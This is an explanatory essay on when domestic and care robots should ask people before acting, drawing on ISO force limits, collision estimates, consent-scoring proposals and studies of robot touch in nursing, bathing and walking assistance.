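The usual design of robot safety software helps explain this gap. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends two separate gates. The first reviews the plan and can call for a new plan or a question to the user. The second enforces physical limits by changing or blocking motor commands. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a similar practice of pairing learned control with fixed limits on speed and force. In such designs, the part that calculates and limits forces does not question the user, so a force-based confirmation rule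 would need it to send its force values to the part that does.

The closest published relative of the rule comes from Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They define a safety margin as

ρ = 1 − F / F_max

The margin is 1 minus the force ratio, so it is −0.28 for the box at 0.8 m/s. They propose that a robot should act only if a cautious prediction of this margin is positive, and otherwise use a "defined fallback". The fallback could be to ask a person, although they do not specify this. They also say that clamping and sharp contact need additional criteria, so the margin alone would not be enough for the drawer.

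### Can a robot predict the force?

The rule must use a force estimated before contact, and the collision formula's estimate can be far off. In Kirschner and colleagues' tests on an imitation of a trapped hand, the formula predicted about 255 N, but the measured forces ranged from 228 to 427 N.

To allow for the worst of those eight measurements, a robot would have to keep its predicted ratio below about 0.6. For the box, that would mean passing the chest at 0.37 m/s instead of 0.62 m/s, assuming the errors are as large for a free chest as for a trapped hand. This would take a few seconds longer, but the robot would still not need to ask.

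Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a more systematic way to choose the allowance. The robot predicts a lower bound for its safety margin, and engineers test the bound in repeated trials. If they accept an error rate of 5 percent, the true margin can fall below the bound in at most 5 of 100 trials. The bound is useful only if the trials include the occlusions, unfamiliar objects and sudden movements that the robot will meet later.

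The robot could then use Derner's penalties to decide, given this uncertainty, whether to proceed, ask or refuse. Suppose it estimates a 90 percent chance that a contact will stay under the limits. If exceeding the limits is as bad as carrying out an unsafe instruction, 90 percent is too low to proceed and too high to refuse, so the robot should ask. Before asking, it should check whether slowing down would raise the chance above 95 percent.

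#### People and edges

The person's movement is hard to predict. If someone leans towards the box at 0.3 m/s while the robot approaches at 0.62 m/s, the predicted force rises from 277 to 411 N, and the ratio from 0.99 to 1.47. The robot can plan for this by assuming people may move towards it, but the more movement it allows for, the slower it has to go.

Pressure is harder to predict than force because it depends on small details of shape. The drawer's edge stays within the 2016 limit for the end joint if it is 4 mm wide, but exceeds it if it is 3.6 mm wide. A camera across the kitchen is unlikely to measure that difference, and the edge may be hidden behind the person's hand. The robot could store measurements of the drawers it uses every day, but it would have to guess the dimensions of a new object.

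A humanoid's hands add more places where a person's finger could get caught. The survey of dexterous hands found no standard for the pinching and crushing hazards of multi-fingered hands. The gaps between the robot's fingers open and close as it changes its grip, so even listing the possible contacts is difficult.

Simulation could help, but it needs a realistic model of the human body. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) finds that earlier test environments did not combine a soft, passively moving human body with calibrated contact forces. It also notes that ISO's limits do not change with context and come with no reusable method for scoring the quality of contact. A robot trained in a simulator with a rigid human might learn to avoid collisions without learning how hard it is touching someone.

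#### Sensing and capping the force

Some recent vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, also take force readings as input. This can help a robot insert a plug or wipe a table. The readings arrive only after contact has begun, so the robot can use them to stop but not to decide in advance whether to ask.

Sensors that detect people at close range give a little more warning. The humanoid maker Generative Bionics is building a robot whose skin senses proximity as well as force, pressure and temperature. In Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026), Daniele Pucci distinguishes a machine that is clever on average from one that is safe in the worst case. This distinction also applies to force prediction, because a model with a small average error can still badly underestimate the force of a blow that injures someone.

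For slow pushes, the robot can avoid much of the problem of predicting force by limiting the force it applies. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with an adjustable force cap for the upper body of a Unitree G1 humanoid. It uses impedance control and scales down the spring-like pull towards the target whenever that pull would exceed the cap. The researchers used caps between 5 and 15 N and demonstrated handshakes, hugs and helping a person stand up.

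Lu and colleagues checked their highest force cap against ISO/TS 15066. A push of 15 N over 0.25 cm² gives a pressure of 60 N/cm², which is half the 2016 limit for clamping at the breastbone but slightly above the 50 N/cm² proposed in 2022. A hug would normally spread the force over a much larger area. They use the ISO limits to justify a ceiling on force, not to decide when the robot should ask.

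For a slow step such as closing a drawer, capping how hard the robot pushes makes the force much easier to know in advance, though it does not limit the force of an impact, because a moving arm also has momentum. The robot could start with a cap of 15 N, which would put an average of 25 N/cm² on a trapped finger, well below the limits proposed in 2022. If the drawer closes, the robot does not need to ask. If the drawer stops, it is stuck or something is in the way, and the robot should look for a hand before it pushes harder. If the robot sees one, or cannot see into the gap, it should ask.

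## Where force limits give the wrong answer about when to ask

A force check works for the drawer and the box because pushing harder does more harm. But some of a household robot's other actions are dangerous or unwelcome at almost no force, so a robot that asks only when the predicted force is too high will sometimes fail to ask when it should. It will also sometimes ask unnecessarily, because some of its hardest pushes endanger nobody.

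### Harm without force

A full mug of tea weighs about 5 N. If a robot sets it on someone's palm, the force is about 4 percent of the 140 N clamping limit for the hand. A robot that used only this limit to decide when to ask would hand over the mug without asking, even though the hot tea could scald the person.

An emergency stop meant to protect a person from the arm could spill the tea on them. Suppose the mug is 8 cm wide and the tea is 1 cm below the rim. The tea reaches the rim if the mug tilts by 14 degrees, or if the robot brakes at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 2.5 m/s². An arm moving at 0.5 m/s brakes that hard when it stops in 0.2 seconds, and sloshing makes a spill likely even with gentler braking.

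The pressure limit would rule out pressing a blade against skin if the robot had the blade's dimensions. A knife edge 0.01 mm wide that touches 1 cm of skin has a contact area of 0.001 cm². A push of 1 N then gives 1,000 N/cm², more than three times the highest clamping limit in the annex. The robot is unlikely to have the width of that edge, so it has to recognize the object as a knife and apply a separate rule.

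With medicines, contact force is irrelevant. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a score for deciding when a robot needs a person's consent again. It combines four quantities between 0 and 1:

- how irreversible the action is
- how much time has passed since the person consented
- how many robots have passed the task along
- how vague the original consent was

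In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees to "daily care assistance", and three hours later the third robot in a chain is about to give them oral medication. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4, and the other three quantities have weights of 0.2 each. Once weighted, the four add up to

0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

The threshold is 0.45, so the robot asks before giving the medicine. Moving a pillow scores only 0.215, so the robot does that without asking. Haklidir chose these weights for illustration and says that real ones would need empirical work. The result is sensitive to these choices, since with a threshold of 0.5 the robot would give the medicine without asking.

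A push can also be harmless where it lands and still make someone fall. Suppose a 70 kg person stands stiffly, with their weight centred 8 cm in front of the backs of their heels, and a robot pushes steadily on their chest at a height of 1.3 m. The person starts to tip backwards when the push exceeds

F = 70 × 9.81 × 0.08 / 1.3 = 42 N

The clamping limit for the chest is 140 N, more than three times as high. A healthy adult would lean into the push or step back, but someone who has just stood up on weak legs might do neither. DGUV's guide to collaborative robots lists the risk of knocking a person over as one reason to limit force, but the chest limit is too high to prevent it.

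The best reply to all these cases is to make force one trigger among several. A robot that passes the force check would still have to pass the others, and it would still try to change the step before asking. One possible set of triggers is:

| Danger | What the robot checks | What it tries first | When it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scald | Temperature and fill level | Fill the mug less, use a lid, put it on the table | Before letting go of the mug |
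| Cut | Type of object | Lay the knife down out of the person's way | If the person wants it handed to them |
| Wrong medicine | Person, drug, dose and time | Nothing | Every time |
| Fall | Whether the person is standing and steady | Wait until they sit down or hold on to something | If it has to pass close to them or touch them |

This weakens the rule's main advantage, which is that outsiders can check it against published numbers. A tester can measure the tea's temperature with a thermometer but has no comparable instrument for judging whether a person looks steady.

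### When the touch is the task

BGIA left deliberate contact out of its 2009 recommendations, and the forces in robot care show why the limits are little help with such contact. In *An Investigation of Responses to Robot-Initiated Touch in a Nursing Context* (Chen, King and colleagues, 2013), a robot wiped the forearms of 56 people with a towel-covered hand. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a robot walked beside 24 people aged 68 to 88, who held its wrist, linked arms with it or rested a forearm on its arm. The table compares the forces with 140 N, the lowest clamping limit for any part of the arm or hand.

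| Contact | Typical force (N) | Share of 140 N |
|---|---|---|
| Robot wipes a forearm (Chen and colleagues) | 2.4 | 2% |
| Person links arms with the robot (Leven and colleagues) | 5.9 | 4% |
| Person holds the robot's wrist (Leven and colleagues) | 9.0 | 6% |
| Person rests a forearm on the robot's arm (Leven and colleagues) | 14.3 | 10% |

Dressing can be similarly gentle. In *Deep Haptic Model Predictive Control for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2017), a robot pulled a hospital gown onto people's arms, and a monitor halted it if the force at its gripper exceeded 10 N. A robot that asked only when contact exceeded the ISO limits would not have asked during any of these tasks.

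People still care about such contact. In the forearm experiment, the robot made the same movements for every participant, but told half that it was cleaning their arm and half that it was comforting them. Only 1 of the 28 people in the cleaning group would have preferred the robot not to touch them, compared with 10 of the 28 in the comfort group. The difference came from what people thought the touch was for, which a force sensor can't detect.

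Mazursky, DeVoe and Sebo (2022), in *Physical Touch from a Robot Caregiver*, found the same preference among 163 people who watched videos of a robot with a patient. Those who saw the robot touch the patient rated the touch's appropriateness at 7.3 out of 9 when it held his wrist to take his temperature, and at 4.5 when it patted his arm to comfort him. These ratings are weaker evidence than ratings from people who were touched themselves.

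A lighter touch doesn't always feel better, either. Linking arms involved the least force of the three contacts in the walking study, but participants liked it least. They rated it 7.4 out of 10 overall, compared with 8.9 for resting a forearm on the robot's arm and 8.6 for walking without any contact.

The parts of the body where people accept touch also differ from the parts that can withstand the most force. In *PrioriTouch*, Madan, Lin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 98 people, many with disabilities or limited mobility, about where a robot could touch them. For practical help, they most often chose the arms, hands and back, and rarely the buttocks or genitals. The annex, however, allows more clamping force on the pelvis (180 N) than on the lower arm (160 N).

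Human carers do not apply the most force where touch is most intimate. In *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (Lakshmipathy, King and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wore pressure-sensing gloves while they washed six volunteers. Gentle wiping was often too light for the sensors to register, even though they could detect 0.04 N. When the clinicians used both hands, most of the high pressures came from the hand supporting the person, not the hand wiping. A force-based trigger for asking would therefore respond to a firm hold on someone's arm long before it responded to a washcloth on a part of the body they would rather wash themselves.

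The limits can also be too strict for contact that a person wants. The annex allows no impacts to the face, and designers of factory cells try to keep robots away from the head. A robot that followed this strictly could not bring a spoon to the mouth of someone who cannot feed themselves. Similarly, some people want a massage firm enough to hurt a little, but the same limits apply whether or not the person asked for a painful squeeze.

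#### Steadying an elbow

A robot helping someone up from a chair can hold their elbow with far less force than the 150 N limit and still startle or offend them. The walking study suggests a simple way to get consent. The robot held out its arm, asked the person to take it, and waited until they had before moving off. Because the person made the contact, the robot did not need a separate "yes", and anyone who disliked the idea could decline by not taking the arm.

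This works only for people who can reach out, and only if there is time. If the person stumbles, the robot may have to grip them immediately, perhaps with more than 150 N of force. If it had to stop and ask first, they would fall. The robot should settle this beforehand, for example by asking on its first day whether it may catch the person if they lose their balance.

### People the tests left out

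The people most likely to need a robot's help are the least like the volunteers whose pain thresholds informed the limits. DGUV says the Mainz pain thresholds "cannot readily be transferred to sick people". Care-robot studies have recruited people similar to those volunteers. The six people the clinicians washed were able-bodied and aged 22 to 31. *Multidimensional Capacitive Sensing for Robot-Assisted Dressing and Bathing* (2019) tested a robot on four people aged 18 to 27 and excluded people with motor impairments. Even the older adults in the walking study were fit and non-frail, and had no cognitive impairment.

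Illness can lower the pain threshold. *Subjects with Knee Osteoarthritis Exhibit Widespread Hyperalgesia to Pressure and Cold* reports that people with worn knee joints are more sensitive to pressure across the body, not just at the knee. They are also among the people who most need help getting out of a chair. *Current Concept of Quantitative Sensory Testing and Pressure Pain Threshold*, a review of studies on neck, shoulder and back pain, found that people with worse pain or disability tend to have lower pressure thresholds. Thresholds also vary with anxiety, so a person who is afraid of the robot may feel pain at a lower pressure. The review found no reliable reference values for these patients, so a standards committee has no number to adopt.

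People with nerve damage may feel little or nothing while a robot injures them. If a robot learned each user's limits by raising the force until the user complained, it would press hardest on the people least able to notice an injury.

Skin tears and fractures, two common injuries in old age, have little to do with the onset of pain. Fragile skin often tears through friction, as when a hand grips a forearm and slides. The annex limits force and pressure but not friction. The gloves in the bathing study could not separate sideways forces from direct ones, so its recordings of skilled carers do not show how much rubbing is safe either. Bones weakened by osteoporosis can break in a fall from standing height, so for someone with osteoporosis, a push of 42 N that tips them over may be far more dangerous than a squeeze of 140 N.

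#### Scaling the limits down

The obvious response is to multiply the limits by a safety factor. Two research groups have done this, using the clamping limits the Magdeburg team proposed in 2022 instead of the higher ISO values.

Madan and colleagues calculate a comfort limit for each body part:

comfort limit = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The sensitivity ratio is the number of survey participants who accepted touch on a given body part, divided by the number for the most accepted part. If half as many people accept touch on one part as on the most accepted part, the ratio is 0.5 and the limit falls to 35 percent of the pain limit. This ranks body parts sensibly, but it treats reluctance to be touched as sensitivity to force, and someone who does not want a robot to touch their stomach will still object to a lighter touch.

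*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* uses a factor of 0.35 for every region. The table shows how much the two methods reduce the limits.

| Clamping limit | Forearm (N) | Abdomen (N) |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, 2016 and 2025 | 160 | 110 |
| Magdeburg proposal, 2022 | 100 | 60 |
| Madan and colleagues, highest possible value | 70 | 42 |
| *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* | 35 | 21 |

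Neither factor comes from measurements on frail people. The benchmark describes its lower limit as a more conservative version of the published one. Even a factor of 0.35 would not spare all healthy people pain. It would reduce the proposed 80 N for the breastbone to 28 N, and according to the Magdeburg team's published curve, about 28 percent of women and 4 percent of men feel pain at or below that force.

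Stricter limits also make tasks harder to complete. The benchmark simulates a robot that touches, pushes and scrubs a person lying in bed. One control method completed 102 of 140 trials, but the robot touched the correct region and stayed under the scaled force limits in only 79 of them. Another method, VoxPoser, touched the simulated person more lightly and steadily but completed only 28 percent of its trials.

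A well-founded limit for frail people would need pain thresholds for each group, measured with the same probes as in the earlier studies. It would also need data on skin tears under friction, fragile bones and repeated contact. Pain data are the easiest to collect, even for children. In *Effect of Social Support in Pain Sensitivity in Children with Cerebral Palsy*, researchers pressed a 1 cm² rubber tip against the forearms of children with and without cerebral palsy until the children signalled pain. The children first got used to painless presses, and none showed distress. The method could supply thresholds for other parts of the body, but it would not show how much force injures a child.

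Researchers could also base force limits on good care instead of pain, by measuring how hard experienced carers hold and wash frail people and keeping robots within that range. The sensing gloves can record these forces, but the existing recordings cover only healthy young adults and leave out the chest and pelvis because of ethics restrictions.

### Hard pushes with nobody in reach

Some steps require a lot of force but don't require the robot to ask first. For example, opening a jammed door might take 200 N, which is more than the annex allows for clamping a hand. If the house is empty, nobody's hand can be clamped, but a rule based on the robot's total push would still make it ask for permission.

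The remedy is to count only forces that can reach a person. A rule that begins by listing the body regions at risk does this automatically, because an empty list means there is no ratio to calculate. (The robot might still ask whether it may risk damaging the door, but that is a question about property.)

Deciding who is in reach is harder than it looks, because a jammed door can give way suddenly. Suppose the arm and the door each contribute an effective mass of 10 kg, and the robot keeps pushing with 200 N over the next 5 cm, which takes a tenth of a second. It adds 200 × 0.05 = 10 joules, and the door swings away at 1 m/s. If somebody is standing behind it, the collision formula gives

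F = 1 × √(13.3 × 25,000) = 577 N

on their chest, about twice the limit for an impact. The robot therefore has to include everyone the door could hit if its resistance vanished, and it usually cannot see behind a closed door. If it cannot be sure that the other side is empty, it should call out before pushing. The same applies to a heavy box on a high shelf, which could fall on someone well beyond the reach of the robot's arm.

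The area must also stay clear. A child can run into a room in a few seconds, so the robot has to keep checking while it pushes and ease off if somebody comes near.

### What a "yes" can change

A person's agreement to contact does not reduce its force, and they cannot withdraw that agreement during an impact. In the earlier example of a robot bumping into a chest, the force peaked after 28 milliseconds, but people need around 200 milliseconds to react even to a signal they expect.

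Asking for confirmation is useful when the answer can change what happens. A robot can ask to find out whether a person wants to be touched, to get people to move out of the way, or to have a mistaken plan corrected. Each purpose needs a different question, and sometimes a different person to answer it.

| Purpose | Example | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to touch | "May I hold your elbow while you stand up?" | The person the robot will touch |
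| A clear area | "Could you move your hand away from the drawer?" | Whoever is in the way, after which the robot checks |
| A correct plan | "Is this the tablet you take at noon?" | Someone who knows the right answer |

A daughter who runs the household robot from her phone may know which pill her father takes, but she cannot feel whether the robot's grip on his arm is comfortable. Her approval should not replace his if he can answer.

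The gap between the person who agrees and the person affected can widen when several robots work together. In one of Haklidir's scenarios, a factory worker agrees to share a workspace with one robot. That robot then arranges for a second one to reroute materials, which changes the layout around the worker without notice or consent. Haklidir proposes storing each consent in a form that robots can check. The record lists who agreed, to which actions, on which parts of the body, for how long and with what exceptions. It also shows whether a robot may pass the permission on, which is not allowed by default.

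Some people cannot give meaningful consent, for instance because of advanced dementia. Someone with the legal authority to decide for them may have to approve the care. Even with that approval, the robot should treat a flinch or an arm pulled away as a refusal.

A person's consent should sometimes raise a force limit meant to prevent pain. An adult who wants a firmer massage can reasonably choose to go beyond the onset of pain, as people do with human therapists. But consent does not make bones or skin stronger, so it should not let the robot exceed a limit meant to prevent injury. This distinction is awkward to apply to ISO's values because only the clamping pressures are based on pain.

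When contact continues, being able to correct the robot matters more than approving it in advance. After a remark such as "my stomach hurts a bit", the system in Madan and colleagues lowers the force limit for that part of the body, moves the arm away, tests new ways of balancing its contacts in a simulation and then resumes. In a bathing test, seven of eight people with no visible mobility limitations preferred it to a simpler method that reacted only when forces became too high. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) asked participants after each trial whether the robot's force had been appropriate. A household robot could ask the same question after the first few times it helps someone dress and adjust its grip based on the answers.

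### Too many questions

A robot that asked before every movement that could trap someone would ask constantly, even at speeds that look slow, because almost any movement near a table, wall or chair could do so. For example, if a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg wipes a table at 0.2 m/s and pins a hand resting there, the formula predicts a force of 173 N, which is 24 percent over the clamping limit. Slowing to 0.16 m/s would bring the force under the limit, so the robot wouldn't need to ask, but it would work more slowly.

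Slowing down does not help with steps that need a steady push, and the scaled limits make the problem worse. If a drawer takes 40 N to close, that force is well within ISO's 160 N limit for a trapped forearm but exceeds the benchmark's 35 N limit. Under the benchmark's limit, the robot would have to wait or ask whenever an arm might be in the opening. Lower limits protect a frail person better, but they would also make the robot interrupt that person more often.

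Even a single announcement can be unwelcome. Chen and colleagues had the robot explain its touch beforehand to half of their participants and afterwards to the rest. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who heard the explanation first reported a less positive mood (25 against 30 on a scale from 10 to 50) and a stronger wish that the robot had not touched them. The voice may have startled them, and the robot's slow reach may already have been warning enough. The robot gave participants no chance to refuse, so the result does not count against asking for consent. It suggests that designers should test how robots ask, and that a visible gesture may sometimes work better than speech.

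The wording of a request for feedback matters too. Madan and colleagues had 11 people correct a robot's touch either in ordinary words or by specifying a change in force in newtons. Ten preferred ordinary words, which they also found less demanding. The researchers moved most of the robot's trial and error into simulation partly because repeated exchanges add to the user's mental workload.

None of this measures whether people approve more carelessly as questions become more frequent, which matters most for safety. They probably do, given the warnings about "approval fatigue" in software. A direct test would have a robot occasionally propose a step with an obvious mistake, vary how many harmless questions came before it, and count how often people noticed. Without such data, a designer cannot say whether five questions a day is safe and fifty is too many.

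A robot can ask fewer questions by asking about a whole activity instead of each touch. With a consent record like Haklidir's, a person could say, "For the next 20 minutes you may wash my arms and back, but not my face." One answer would cover dozens of strokes, and the robot would ask again only if the time ran out or it needed to wash somewhere else.

Haklidir sets a stricter rule for vulnerable people. Physical contact with them always requires fresh, direct consent, however low the risk score. Asking before every stroke of a washcloth would make a bath unbearable. A more practical reading of the rule is that the robot must ask at the start of each bath and stop as soon as the person pulls away.
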